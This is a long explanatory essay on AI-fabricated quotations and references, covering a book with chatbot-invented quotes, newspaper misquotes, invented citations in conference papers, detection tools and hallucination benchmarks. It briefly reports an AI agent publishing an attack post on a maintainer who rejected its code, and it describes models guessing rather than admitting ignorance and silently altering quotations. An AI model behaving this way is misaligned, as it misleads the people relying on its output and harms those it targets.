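Broussard's quotation shows that a quotation missing from its cited source isn't necessarily invented. A checker who searched her book would not have found the words and might have concluded that a chatbot had made them up. Honest researchers also mix up their sources, and Broussard could not tell whether AI had caused the error.

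### What the publisher's editors checked

About 30 people worked on the book, according to Harbinger. Rosenbaum writes that editors and proofreaders asked questions and challenged citations. BenBella did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment, so this is only the author's account.

Checking citations can mean noticing that one is missing, trying a link, or looking for the quoted words in the source. Only the last check would have exposed the two quotations attributed to Barrett, because *How Emotions Are Made* is a real book. Anyone with an electronic copy could have searched it for a phrase in under a minute. Either nobody did this for the two quotations or nobody acted on the result.

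Publishers have a financial reason not to check facts. A senior nonfiction editor at a major house told *New York* about finding many errors in manuscripts. Superiors repeatedly replied that the publisher couldn't hire a fact-checker, because that would shift responsibility for the facts from the author to the company. Barbara McQuade, who has written a book on disinformation, argues, by contrast, in *How Book Publishers Can Combat Misinformation* (Publishers Weekly, 2024) that publishers owe the public accurate facts. Rosenbaum eventually paid for a page-by-page correction himself and published a revised edition. He texted Swisher to confirm her words for the new version of the passage quoting her.

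Checking every quotation may cost more than a publisher will spend, but checking even a small sample would have had a good chance of exposing the problem. If the book had 400 quotations, roughly its number of citations, and 26 were faulty, an editor who looked up 20 at random in their sources would have had about a 75 percent chance of finding at least one faulty quotation. Finding an invented quotation in the sample would have been a good reason to check the other 380.

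### How editing hides the errors that remain

Rosenbaum writes that the chatbots' errors were at first "easy to spot and squash". They included web addresses that led nowhere, quotations with no source, and false DOIs, the permanent identifiers publishers give papers. He and his editors caught errors like these, but some of "the errors that read cleanly" survived.

Editing creates a selection effect. It removes the false quotations that look false, so those left in the manuscript look more authentic, on average, than the full set the chatbot supplied.

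Suppose a chatbot supplies 40 false quotations, of which 30 have a visible flaw, such as a dead link, and 10 have none. If each editorial round catches half of the remaining flawed ones, about one of them will be left after five rounds. All 10 without a visible flaw will also be left, and more rounds of the same kind would not catch them. An editor checking for visible flaws would find three-quarters of the false quotations at the start, but only about one in 11 of those left after five rounds.

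The manuscript in this example went from 40 false quotations to 11, but it looks more accurate than it is. A reader who finds late in editing that dozens of links all work will trust the quotations more, although by then working links mostly show that somebody has already fixed the broken ones.

An editor's query can also lead an author to fix a visible flaw without removing the error behind it. If an editor reports a dead link beneath an invented quotation, the author may replace it with a link to a real book by the same speaker. The quotation is still false, but it now passes a check that the source exists. Glass's editors had a similar effect when they asked him for details and he invented them.

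An author who asks a chatbot for quotations is usually the first person to screen them, and will probably discard the absurd ones and keep those that suit the chapter. The invented quotations that remain may fit the argument better than many of the real ones, because a chatbot can write what the chapter needs, which a real person may never have quite said.

Rosenbaum also claims that AI altered quotations during editing, saying it "fixed" some that "it felt it could improve". This could explain the McIntyre quotation, half of which is real, but it is less likely to explain the Barrett quotations, which contradict her own account of emotion. Rosenbaum's habit of asking a chatbot for quotations is a simpler explanation for those. Checking his old drafts could test the claim, since any quotation that AI altered should appear in its correct form before the edit.

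### A politician's speech and a programmer's blog

On 14 April 2026, about a month before it reported on Rosenbaum, *The New York Times* published a quotation made up by AI. An article about Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, quoted the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, as calling politicians who switched parties "turncoats" in a speech in March. Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* reports that the passage stayed online until 1 May, when the paper replaced it with real quotations from a speech Poilievre gave in April.

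The paper's Canada bureau chief had used an AI tool, which summarised Poilievre's views and presented the summary as a quotation. In the excerpt from their note in Columbia Journalism Review's *Erroneous AI* (2026), the editors write that the paper "learned" of this but do not say from whom. They add that the reporter should have checked what the tool returned.

A search for the speech would probably have exposed the invented quotation. A national party leader's speeches are usually recorded, and other reporters usually cover them, so a striking phrase that appeared nowhere else would have been suspicious. Asking Poilievre's office might have worked less well, because if the summary matched his views, his staff could easily have assumed that he had said it.

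The other article appeared in February 2026 on Ars Technica, a technology news site. It covered a dispute involving Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Shambaugh had rejected a code change from what he took to be an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, and a post attacking him then appeared on the agent's website. The article attributed several sentences to Shambaugh's blog that weren't there, including a warning that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace".

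Shambaugh updated his blog to say that he had neither written nor said the quoted words and had not spoken to Ars Technica. The site pulled the article on the day it appeared, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Benj Edwards, one of the pulled article's two authors, said he had been ill and in a hurry, and had accidentally quoted ChatGPT's paraphrase of the blog instead of the blog itself.

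Anyone could have found the error by opening the blog and searching the page for one of the quoted sentences. This would have been more reliable than writing to Shambaugh, who did not reply when 404 Media's reporter contacted him that same Friday.

The error at Ars Technica lasted less than a day, and the one about Poilievre lasted 17 days. Shambaugh was the subject of the Ars Technica article, which misquoted a page he had written that week. Poilievre gives many speeches, and the article that quoted him was about someone else. Like the people in Blair's articles, he may never have noticed the quotation or may have had little reason to object to it.

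Rules about AI did not prevent either error. Ars Technica already banned AI-generated material unless the article clearly labelled it and used it as a demonstration. Edwards broke the rule without realising it, because he thought he was copying Shambaugh's words. An AI-text detector would have been little help with a few sentences in an otherwise human-written article. After the Poilievre correction, *The New York Times* reminded its freelancers not to submit AI-generated material, although the writer of the corrected article had been a bureau chief. A spokesperson told Columbia Journalism Review that the reminder had nothing to do with recent events.

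Having knowledgeable people review a model's text does not always help either. McClatchy, an American newspaper chain, uses an AI tool to rewrite its reporters' stories for different audiences. In one rewritten article about sexual assault allegations, a sentence mixed up the experiences of different women. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the reporters behind the original story had reviewed the new version and missed this. McClatchy maintains that its journalists confirmed the article was factual, and that an editor changed it because one attribution was unclear. A reporter who remembers every statement in a story may still overlook that the rewrite attributes one of them to the wrong witness.

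At least two outlets falsely quoted the digital rights group EFF within one year. EFF also cites an Associated Press report about a Wyoming newspaper reporter who filed at least seven stories with AI-generated quotations attributed to six people.

### Why the quotations were believable

When someone asks a language model for a quotation from a particular thinker, the model becomes more likely to produce words associated with that thinker. The quotation can fairly summarize the thinker's position in sentences the thinker never said or wrote.

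Rosenbaum's book quoted McIntyre, a research fellow at Boston University's Center for Philosophy and History of Science, as saying that people use falsehood "to displace truth as a societal value". McIntyre told The New York Times that the ideas in the quotations it had flagged were "concordant with my work". He thought someone could say this about his work "without the quotation marks", but to his knowledge he had never used the phrase about societal value.

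Quoting someone directly means claiming that they used those exact words, as well as that they hold the view. An editor who knows McIntyre's work can judge whether he would hold such a view, but that doesn't establish whether he put it in those words. The speaker's memory can also be wrong, which is presumably why McIntyre said "to my knowledge". The reliable test is to find the words in a text or recording.

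The other speakers found the quotations much less convincing. Barrett objected that emotions are not reactions, and that the brain itself creates the emotional or social meaning of the signals it receives. The book had her implying the opposite on both points. Swisher joked that ChatGPT made her sound stuffy. The quotations resembled what a general reader might expect from a psychologist or a technology journalist, which was enough to satisfy editors who didn't know the speakers' work in detail. An editor who had read Barrett closely might have caught hers, but few publishers could find an expert on every person a book quotes.

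The sociologist Steve Fuller, whom Rosenbaum had interviewed for the book, is less troubled by this. According to MediaPost's *Steve Fuller And The Trouble With Truth* (2026), he suggested that AI's mixing and matching of quotations might produce something that "effectively is the truth". That may be true of ideas, since a good paraphrase can be clearer than the original, but readers also treat a quotation as a record of what someone said. For example, voters who already knew that a politician disapproved of his opponents may still judge him for calling them turncoats, which is unfair if a chatbot chose the word.

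Human fabricators usually have a reason to make a story vivid. Glass invented a condom named after Monica Lewinsky, and Relotius invented a sign reading "Mexicans Keep Out", because editors and readers enjoy such details. A language model has no such incentive, and the sentences it attributed to Shambaugh and McIntyre are abstract and rather dull. An editor who checks only surprising claims would therefore be more likely to check Glass's inventions than these sentences.

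This contrast rests on a few examples, and some of the quotations Rosenbaum received were "spectacular". A model asked for a vivid quotation can presumably supply one. Blandness would also be a poor cue because real experts often say bland things.

### An author who believes the quotation

An author who sincerely believes a quotation is real may give an editor none of the cues that, in Levine's theory, lead people to doubt. If she asks whether he is sure, he will sincerely say yes. The better she is at judging honesty, the more his answer will reassure her.

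Rosenbaum's openness about AI probably had the same effect. Lasica, an old friend who had interviewed him, wrote an article for the book's release, *When AI becomes the deceiver in the room*, which describes him as using AI daily but with "a journalist's skeptical eye". The book also had a foreword by the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa and praise from several prominent journalists. None of them had promised to check the quotations, but their names would have made most readers less inclined to check.

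But a writer can be sincere and still careless. Rosenbaum knew from experience that the chatbot's quotations could be badly wrong. He takes responsibility for the errors and concedes that he should have caught them. Edwards worked for a site that had for years covered the risks of relying on AI, as its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, noted. Both men understood the general danger, but that didn't help them identify which sentence was false.

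An editor will learn more by asking for the page or recording that contains the quotation than by asking whether the author is confident. Harbinger's page similarly advises chatbot users to open every link and confirm that the exact words are there. An honest author will check and often find the mistake himself, though a fabricator can respond with forged notes, as Glass did.

Sincere authors also tend to concede quickly when questioned. Rosenbaum admitted the day after Mullin called that some of the quotations were false or misattributed, and Ars Technica withdrew its article within hours. Relotius knew he had invented his scenes. After Moreno accused him, he doctored an email to defend himself and did not admit the fabrication for almost four weeks.

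## Invented references in peer-reviewed papers, 2023–2026

Thousands of papers with invented references have passed peer review since 2023, including some at the leading AI conferences. References should be easier to check than quotations, because each one names a document that a library or database should have.

NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious of these, accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, about a quarter of those submitted. At least three reviewers had read each accepted paper. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues list 100 references from these papers that they consider wholly or partly confabulated. They work for GPTZero, which makes a reference checker as well as the AI-text detector that Epoch AI tested, so they had a commercial interest in finding many. They put the number of affected papers at 51 in their text but 53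 in the heading of their table. News reports repeated the figure of 53, but the table contains 51 different titles. Forty-seven of these papers have only one or two of the listed references, and one has 13.

Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, quotes the NeurIPS board as saying that it had instructed reviewers to flag hallucinations. At least eight of the 100 invented references were recognizable as fake without an outside check, because they listed authors such as "Firstname Lastname", "John Doe and Jane Smith" and "Author Song and AnotherAuthor Zhang", or had identification numbers ending in "XXXX". The conference had received 21,575 submissions, so the reviewers probably never read these reference lists closely.

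### One reference, field by field

In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted the 100 references into five categories. Several examples below involve arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. Each paper on arXiv gets a number.

| Category | What is wrong | References | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | Nothing matches a real work | 66 | A paper on financial forecasting by "J. Smith and A. Patel", in a journal that does not exist |
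| Partial attribute corruption | Real and invented details are mixed | 27 | A real paper, "MuSR", with two authors missing, one added and the wrong conference |
| Identifier hijacking | A working number or link leads to a different paper | 4 | "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL", with another paper's arXiv number |
| Placeholder hallucination | The model left a blank unfilled | 2 | "Firstname Lastname and Others" |
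| Semantic hallucination | The title suits the field but does not exist | 1 | An article by "Nanda, N.", probably Neel Nanda, who wrote several similar ones |

These categories overlap, and Ansari was the only coder. Ansari's main finding, that every reference combined at least two kinds of failure, follows from the method, which gave each reference a primary and a secondary category. The secondary categories still show that, in addition to their main fault, 63 of the references had a plausible invented title and 29 had an identifier belonging to another paper.

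Readers can compare the invented details of one reference in the paper "AutoSciDACT" with the real ones, because the paper's authors later told GPTZero which work they had meant to cite.

| Field | As published | Correct reference |
|---|---|---|
| First author | Mehdi Azabou | Mehdi Azabou |
| Next two authors | Micah Weber, Wenlin Ma | Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar, Ran Liu |
| Title | "Mineclip: Multimodal neural exploration of clip latents for automatic video annotation" | "Mine your own view: Self-supervised learning through across-sample prediction" |
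| Published on | arXiv | arXiv |
| arXiv number | 2210.02870 | 2102.10106 |
| Year | 2022 | 2021 |

Only the first author, the website and the word "mine" from the real title are correct. The arXiv number is real but leads to an unrelated paper, so a reviewer who clicked on it would see a working page. The first four digits of an arXiv number give the year and month, and 2210 means October 2022, which matches the invented year. The invented title sounds like computer science, and the details of the reference are consistent with each other. A reviewer would have to compare the title with the paper at that number to notice the problem.

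GPTZero had found no match for the reference's listed authors or title, and Ansari treated it as a total fabrication. If the authors' explanation is right, it is a garbled version of a real reference and belongs in the second category. Some of the other 65 may also have started as real references that nobody can now identify. This weakens Ansari's conclusion that language models usually invent sources instead of corrupting real ones.

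Familiar names can make an invented reference more convincing. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found that real researchers named in invented references had published 68.8 percent more papers than those named in comparable real references. A reviewer is therefore quite likely to have heard of them. Stringhini and Blackburn (2026), in *Is This the Real Life?*, describe an invented reference that named one of a conference's program chairs as the author. The title was so close to that of a real paper that the chair had to check their own publications to be sure they had not written it.

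### How common they are

GPTZero published only 100 confirmed cases, so its total is a minimum. Researchers have since run larger audits, but the rates are hard to compare because each audit counts something different. For instance, in *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) found a reference to a real brain-imaging study that left out two of its six authors. They don't count omissions as hallucinations if the other details are correct, whereas GPTZero's definition includes dropped authors.

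*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a letter to *The Lancet* about biomedical papers, is the narrowest of the large audits. It covered only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026). The audit counted a reference as fabricated if that number did not match the cited details and the title was missing from the major databases.

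*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined three language technology conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP). It counted a paper if one of its references corresponded to no work that could be found, or only to a similar work that differed in at least two key details, such as the title and the authors. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) used the program RefChecker on four computer science conferences, and counted nonexistent works and substantially wrong author lists but not wrong years or venues.

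Zhao and colleagues measured the share of references whose titles they couldn't find in scholarly databases, then subtracted the pre-ChatGPT share, which presumably came from ordinary mistakes and gaps in the databases. They treated the excess as confabulated, without classifying individual references.

| Audit | Papers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | About 2.5 million biomedical papers, January 2023 to February 2026 | One paper in 2,828 affected in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, one in 277 in early 2026 |
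| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 conference papers, 2024 and 2025 | 20 papers affected in 2024 (0.28%), 275 in 2025 (2.59%) |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Accepted papers at ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and USENIX Security | About one paper in 20 at NeurIPS and USENIX Security in 2025 had at least two such references |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2.5 million papers in four repositories, 2020 to 2025 | About 147,000 invented references in 2025 |

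RefChecker's rate for NeurIPS is much higher than GPTZero's. GPTZero listed about one in 95 of the papers it scanned, counting those with a single invented reference. In 50 of the listed papers, Stringhini and Blackburn also found 36 invented references that GPTZero had not listed. Despite its commercial interest, the company seems to have reported only a small part of the problem.

The two largest audits differ even more. In the *Lancet*, Topaz and colleagues reported finding 4,046 fabricated references over three years in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 8,140 entered the same archive in August 2025 alone. One likely reason is that Topaz and colleagues left out references without an identifier, which made up more than a fifth of the total. Invented references may well be more common among these, since a work that does not exist has no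 identifier of its own.

Zhao's estimate may also be too high. It assumes that the rate of ordinary failures stayed the same after 2022, so if authors now cite more recent or obscure sources that the databases lack, the excess would include real works. But the method misses invented references that other authors have copied, because it accepts any title that several papers cite. The figure of 147,000 is partly a projection, because the data ended in August and the researchers assumed the trend continued until December.

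The increase in invented references is much better established than their level. Both audits found that the increase became steepest around mid-2024. Zhao and colleagues also found more invented references in arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44). The correlation doesn't establish the cause of any single case. Topaz and colleagues point out that fabricated references can also come from deliberate misconduct or from paper mills, businesses that produce papers for sale.

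Most invented references also survive the later stages of publication. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals, and 85.3 percent of those references remained in the published versions. Some may have been real works missing from the databases, so editors had no reason to remove them. Choosing a better journal gives only limited protection, because rates were clearly lower in the top tenth of biomedical journals by impact and clearly higher in the bottom tenth, with no consistent trend in between. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4 percent of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected.

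### How an automated check works

Stringhini and Blackburn built a free program called Hallucinator and used it while chairing two conferences. It works roughly as follows, and most similar tools use some version of the same steps.

1. The program extracts the reference list from the PDF and splits it into separate references.
2. It divides each reference into authors, title and any DOI or arXiv number.
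3. It searches for the title in databases such as Crossref, which holds publishers' records, and PubMed.
4. It compares the authors and title with the record it finds, and checks that any identifier leads to the same work.
5. A person searches by hand for every reference that the program could not match.

Title matching has to tolerate small errors. Sakai and colleagues counted how many single-letter changes would turn one title into the other, divided by the length of the longer title, and subtracted the result from 1. They accepted scores of 0.9 or more. "Deep leaning" differs from "Deep learning" by one letter in 13 characters, so it scores 0.92 and passes. If an author cites "Mine your own view" without its subtitle, it scores 0.23 against the full title and fails, although the paper is real and easy to find.

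Stringhini and Blackburn tested Hallucinator on 2,649 references from 50 of the papers on GPTZero's list. It flagged 172 references, of which 107 were invented and 65 were false alarms. Of GPTZero's 100 references, it caught 71 and misread the titles of three. Authors had already corrected the other 26.

About half of the false alarms (32) came from trouble reading the PDF, such as a journal's name running into the title. Another 23 came from differences in how papers and databases list authors. A reference to a chapter in an edited book, for example, may name the editor instead of the chapter's author. The last ten were real works, including old papers and data sets, that the databases did not contain. Database errors can also make a correct reference look wrong. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match, and in 229 cases the published PDF was right and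 the publisher's data was wrong.

Errors in reading PDFs can invalidate a citation audit. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, revisits his own earlier report that 17 percent of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. His program had often copied extra text when extracting DOIs, so valid ones failed, and it had found no citations in 16 of the papers. When he read the references from the papers' source files and checked doubtful ones by hand, none of the 939 "phantoms" from his first audit was invented. He did find 13 other references that were invented, 0.14 percent of those he could check, and the first audit had missed all of them.

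Nine of the 13 references combined a real work's subject with invented authors and a changed title or venue, much like the reference in "AutoSciDACT". An automated comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine.

An invented reference can also pass a careless search because other papers have already cited it. Google Scholar creates entries for works found only in reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries for works they could not trace. Stringhini and Blackburn noticed that such entries had no PDF and that the papers citing them were AI-generated. Finding the document is therefore much better evidence that a reference is real than finding an entry with the right title.

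### What five tools caught

In July 2026, Badalova and Mayr compared five free tools on 104 references they had checked by hand. Thirty-three had a problem, which could be an invented work, a wrong DOI or the wrong venue. The rates below are calculated from their counts.

| Tool | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 97% | 51% | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 94% | 48% | 48% |
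| Hallucinator | 88% | 39% | 51% |
| HalRef | 73% | 75% | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 28% | 47% |

Even the best of these tools was wrong in about half of its flags. HalRef flagged real references slightly more often than problematic ones, so its flags were useless here. This may be because it is designed for papers in ACL's format. The test was small, though. Its references came from three documents, and one of them contained 26 of the 33 problematic ones.

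Hallucinator's false-alarm rate of 39 percent is also far higher than in its developers' own test, where it wrongly flagged about 2.6 percent of the real references. The developers designed it for computer science papers, and all 50 papers in their test were from NeurIPS. Russinovich's audit reports that usually fewer than 1 percent of references were hallucinated, so it must have excluded most warnings of the kind that Badalova and Mayr counted. Their RefChecker result therefore does not mean that half of the audit's cases were false alarms.

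Invented references would also be much rarer in ordinary use than in either test. Zhao and colleagues put the rate on arXiv at 0.39 percent in August 2025, or 39 in every 10,000 references. If Hallucinator caught all 39 and wrongly flagged 2.6 percent of the real references, or about 260, only 13 percent of its flags would be right. Similarly, Sakai and colleagues checked 2,950 papers that their program had flagged and confirmed an invented reference in 295.

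Papers with several flagged references were much more likely to contain an invented one than papers with a single flag. About 5 percent of the papers with one flagged reference had an invented one, compared with 77 percent of those with four or more. Conference organisers could start with the second group but would miss many cases by stopping there, because about two-thirds of the papers with invented references had only one or two flags.

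A person can usually settle a false alarm with a quick search. Russinovich and colleagues spent about four cents per paper in one automated scan. At that price, scanning all of NeurIPS 2025 would cost about $210, not counting the time people spend checking the flags.

### Checking a few references by hand

A reviewer without such a tool could look up a few references at random. Suppose a paper has 50 references, of which two are invented, and the reviewer checks *n* of them. The chance of missing both is (50 − *n*)/50 × (49 − *n*)/49. With five checks, this is 45/50 × 44/49, or 81 percent, so the reviewer has a 19 percent chance of finding at least one. Ten checks raise the chance to 36 percent and 25 checks to 76 percent. The reviewer would need 34 checks, about two-thirds of the list, for a 90 percent chance.

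If two of a paper's 50 references are invented, three reviewers who each check five at random have a 47 percent chance of finding at least one, or 51 percent if they all check different references. A reviewer who knows the field can do better by skipping papers she has read. If she has read 30 of the 50, both invented references must be among the other 20, and checking ten of those gives her a 76 percent chance of finding at least one. But she has to compare the whole reference with the paper she remembers. If she skips every reference with an author she recognises, she may skip the invented ones.

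Spot checks work much better on papers with many invented references. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* mentions an editorial, co-written by editors of a higher education journal, in which at least nine of the 31 references did not exist or listed the wrong journal or authors. Checking five references at random would have found at least one of these about 85 percent of the time. Most of the affected NeurIPS papers had only one or two, so catching them reliably would have required checking the whole list.

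### Real references that do not support the claim

All of these methods check only whether a reference exists, so they miss citations of real papers that do not support the claim. Zhao and colleagues consider this kind of error more common than nonexistent references, and reliable ways to detect it are still being developed. Checking whether a paper supports a claim often takes judgement as well as time, because the paper may support a weaker version.

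An author can replace each flagged reference with a real one on the same subject without reading it, as with dead links in a book manuscript. Stringhini and Blackburn recognise that an AI system could use their program to do this, but they would still prefer a real reference to an invented one, because readers can at least compare it with the claim.

They are less satisfied when authors merely correct an invented reference, because the sentence it was supposed to support stays in the paper. A correction is enough if the authors meant to cite a real work and a program garbled its details. But if a model wrote the sentence and the reference together, there may never have been any evidence for the claim.

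### What an invented reference shows about a paper

The NeurIPS board responded to GPTZero's list by arguing that even if 1.1 percent of papers had incorrect references because of language models, the papers' content was "not necessarily invalidated". For example, an author might have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked for a formatted reference.

"AutoSciDACT" gave a similar explanation, and many researchers do not look closely at formatted references. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5 percent copied references in BibTeX, a standard bibliography format, without checking them. Sakai and colleagues add that authors can pick up an invented reference from Google Scholar or a reference manager without using a language model themselves. They therefore oppose immediate penalties and would rather give authors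 tools to check their papers before submission.

In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University, Jessica replied that conferences should treat invented references like invented experimental results. Authors cite earlier work to support their claims, so an invented reference is invented evidence, whatever its origin. She describes a friend who gave a model a complete and correct list of references and asked it only to fix the formatting. The model added a nonexistent paper and listed the friend and several renowned researchers as its authors. Jessica accepts that this was an accident but still holds the friend responsible, because AI researchers know that models make such errors and should leave time to check.

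How much an invented reference matters depends largely on what it is used for. A mathematical proof doesn't become wrong because the introduction cites a nonexistent survey, but it does have a gap if one of its steps relies on a theorem from a nonexistent paper. Stringhini and Blackburn take a stricter view and argue that nothing in a paper with invented references can be trusted. There is some evidence that such references accompany other problems. Zhao and colleagues found that the rate of invented references was 4.5 times as high in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected as in those they accepted. But Russinovich and colleagues found likely invented references even in award-winning papers.

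Several conferences have decided to reject any paper with an invented reference. According to Stringhini and Blackburn, USENIX Security rejected 21 of 1,181 submissions in one cycle for this reason. They themselves rejected eight of 408 at ACSAC, also a security conference.

The most severe case was at ACL, the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Its chairs scanned the final versions of papers accepted for 2026 and had people check every flagged reference. They rejected more than 100 papers, though some authors might already have made travel plans. The chairs considered citing nonexistent literature a breach of the association's ethics policy, whether a person or a model made it up. The association later decided that the authors would have to resubmit through the normal process.

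This rule is simple and gives authors a strong reason to check their references, but it treats someone whose software garbled a real reference the same as someone who never had a source. Organisers could often tell the two apart by asking for a copy of the cited work and the passage that supports the claim. "AutoSciDACT" could point to a real paper, but it would still have had to show that the paper supported its claim.

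## Tests for machine confabulation

Published confabulation rates for 2026 language models range from 2 percent to 59 percent, mainly because the tests count different things.

### How often current models confabulate

The highest figure comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a hallucination rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, and 55 percent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The rate is the share of factual questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it either answers wrongly or declines to answer. If a model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59 percent would mean that it got about 24 of the others wrong and declined to answer 16. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the questions correctly than Astra, so a model can answer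 many questions correctly and still often guess on the rest.

OpenAI's own figures are much lower. According to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September with a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent, compared with 12.2 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Within hours it changed these figures to 2 and 9.4 percent, and by the next evening it had changed them back. A spokesperson said most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs. Two Stanford researchers complained that the system card, the safety report published with a model, did not give the number of test items.

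OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. The company therefore expects error rates on them to be much higher than in ordinary use. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor and was less likely to repeat the error a user had flagged.

Neither company's test covers references, which writers often ask models for. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references on subjects such as structural engineering and climate science, and looked them up in three scholarly databases. The share he classed as invented ranged from 11.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models were not always better. Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5 (48.8 percent). GPT-5-mini did far better than GPT-4o-mini (45.3 percent), but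 it also gave fewer than half as many references.

These rates are probably too high. Naser had another model search the web for 75 of the references he had classed as invented, and it found eight. His main figures also appear to count near matches as invented, although 71 of the 75 near matches he rechecked were real. Most of the models were small or had already been replaced by newer ones.

Every model invented a larger share of its references when Naser asked for "recent and influential" ones than when he asked for "seminal and foundational" ones. The size of the difference is uncertain. He gives overall rates of 74.1 and 55.0 percent, but only 42 percent of all references in his main table were unconfirmed, so the two rates must come from a different count.

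A model that can search the web should do better, since it can copy an address from a page it has found. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses that ten such systems from 2025 cited. An address counted as invented if it did not work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. By this measure, 3 to 13 percent of the addresses were invented, though some may have belonged to real pages that the archive had never saved.

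The two "deep research" agents tested, which run many searches and write long reports, invented 10.7 percent of their addresses, compared with 4.8 percent for models that searched only once. The agents' combined rate mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied nearly three-quarters of their addresses and invented 13.3 percent of its own. OpenAI's invented 3.5 percent, a lower rate than most of the simpler systems. How an agent handles its search results therefore probably matters more than how long its report is.

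A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) checked whether the sources cited by models supported their answers to 800 medical questions. About 30 percent of the individual statements from GPT-4o with web search had no support in the sources it cited.

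| What the test counted | Models | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses, as a share of questions the model could not answer | GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Errors, by OpenAI's own hallucination measure | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% |
| References not confirmed in scholarly databases | Ten mostly small or older models | 11–57% |
| Web addresses that probably never existed | Ten systems with web search, 2025 | 3–13% |
| Statements that the cited source did not support | GPT-4o with web search | About 30% |

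These rates don't apply to published text, because authors and editors remove some errors first. They also depend heavily on the subject. Naser cites a study in which GPT-4o invented 6 percent of its references on major depression but 28 to 29 percent on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. In another study he cites, the rate exceeded 80 percent for questions about lower-income countries. Lasorsa and Dai found that human fabricators also favoured remote places, presumably because such stories are hard to check, whereas a model has had less text about these places to learn from.

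### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and testing reward models for guessing. The argument has two parts.

The first concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with the easier task of sorting true statements from plausible false ones. They show that a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its rate of sorting errors. A model can learn facts that follow patterns, such as the rules of spelling, but a person's birthday follows none, so a model that has rarely seen it can only produce a plausible date. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

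Later training could teach the model to decline such questions. According to the second part of the argument, this has not worked better because most of the tests that developers compete on give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 percent chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by declining, so the highest-scoring model will be one that always guesses.

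Kalai and colleagues propose changing how existing tests are scored. Suppose the instructions ask the model to answer only if its chance of being right is above a threshold *t*. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and an abstention scores zero. With a threshold of 75 percent, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or three points. A model with a 50 percent chance of being right would then lose a point on average by answering (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1), while one with a 90 percent chance would gain 0.6, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above the threshold. They think that adding more hallucination tests would do little good as long as the leading benchmarks still reward guessing.

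Anthropic reported a trade-off of this kind for Claude Mythos 5.1. The model declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net accuracy score was slightly lower, but it would have ranked higher on a test that counted only correct answers.

Human ratings add to the incentive created by test scores. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that developers also train models on these ratings, and that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Rescoring benchmarks would not change those preferences. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. The proof concerns models that must answer every question. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that looked up answers in a fixed database,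 and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate, though few people would want to use it.

A writer who asks a chatbot for a quotation will therefore usually get one. When Rosenbaum asked chatbots for quotations on a subject, the most accurate reply would often have been "I can't find one," but ordinary test scoring discourages that reply.

### Asking the same question several times

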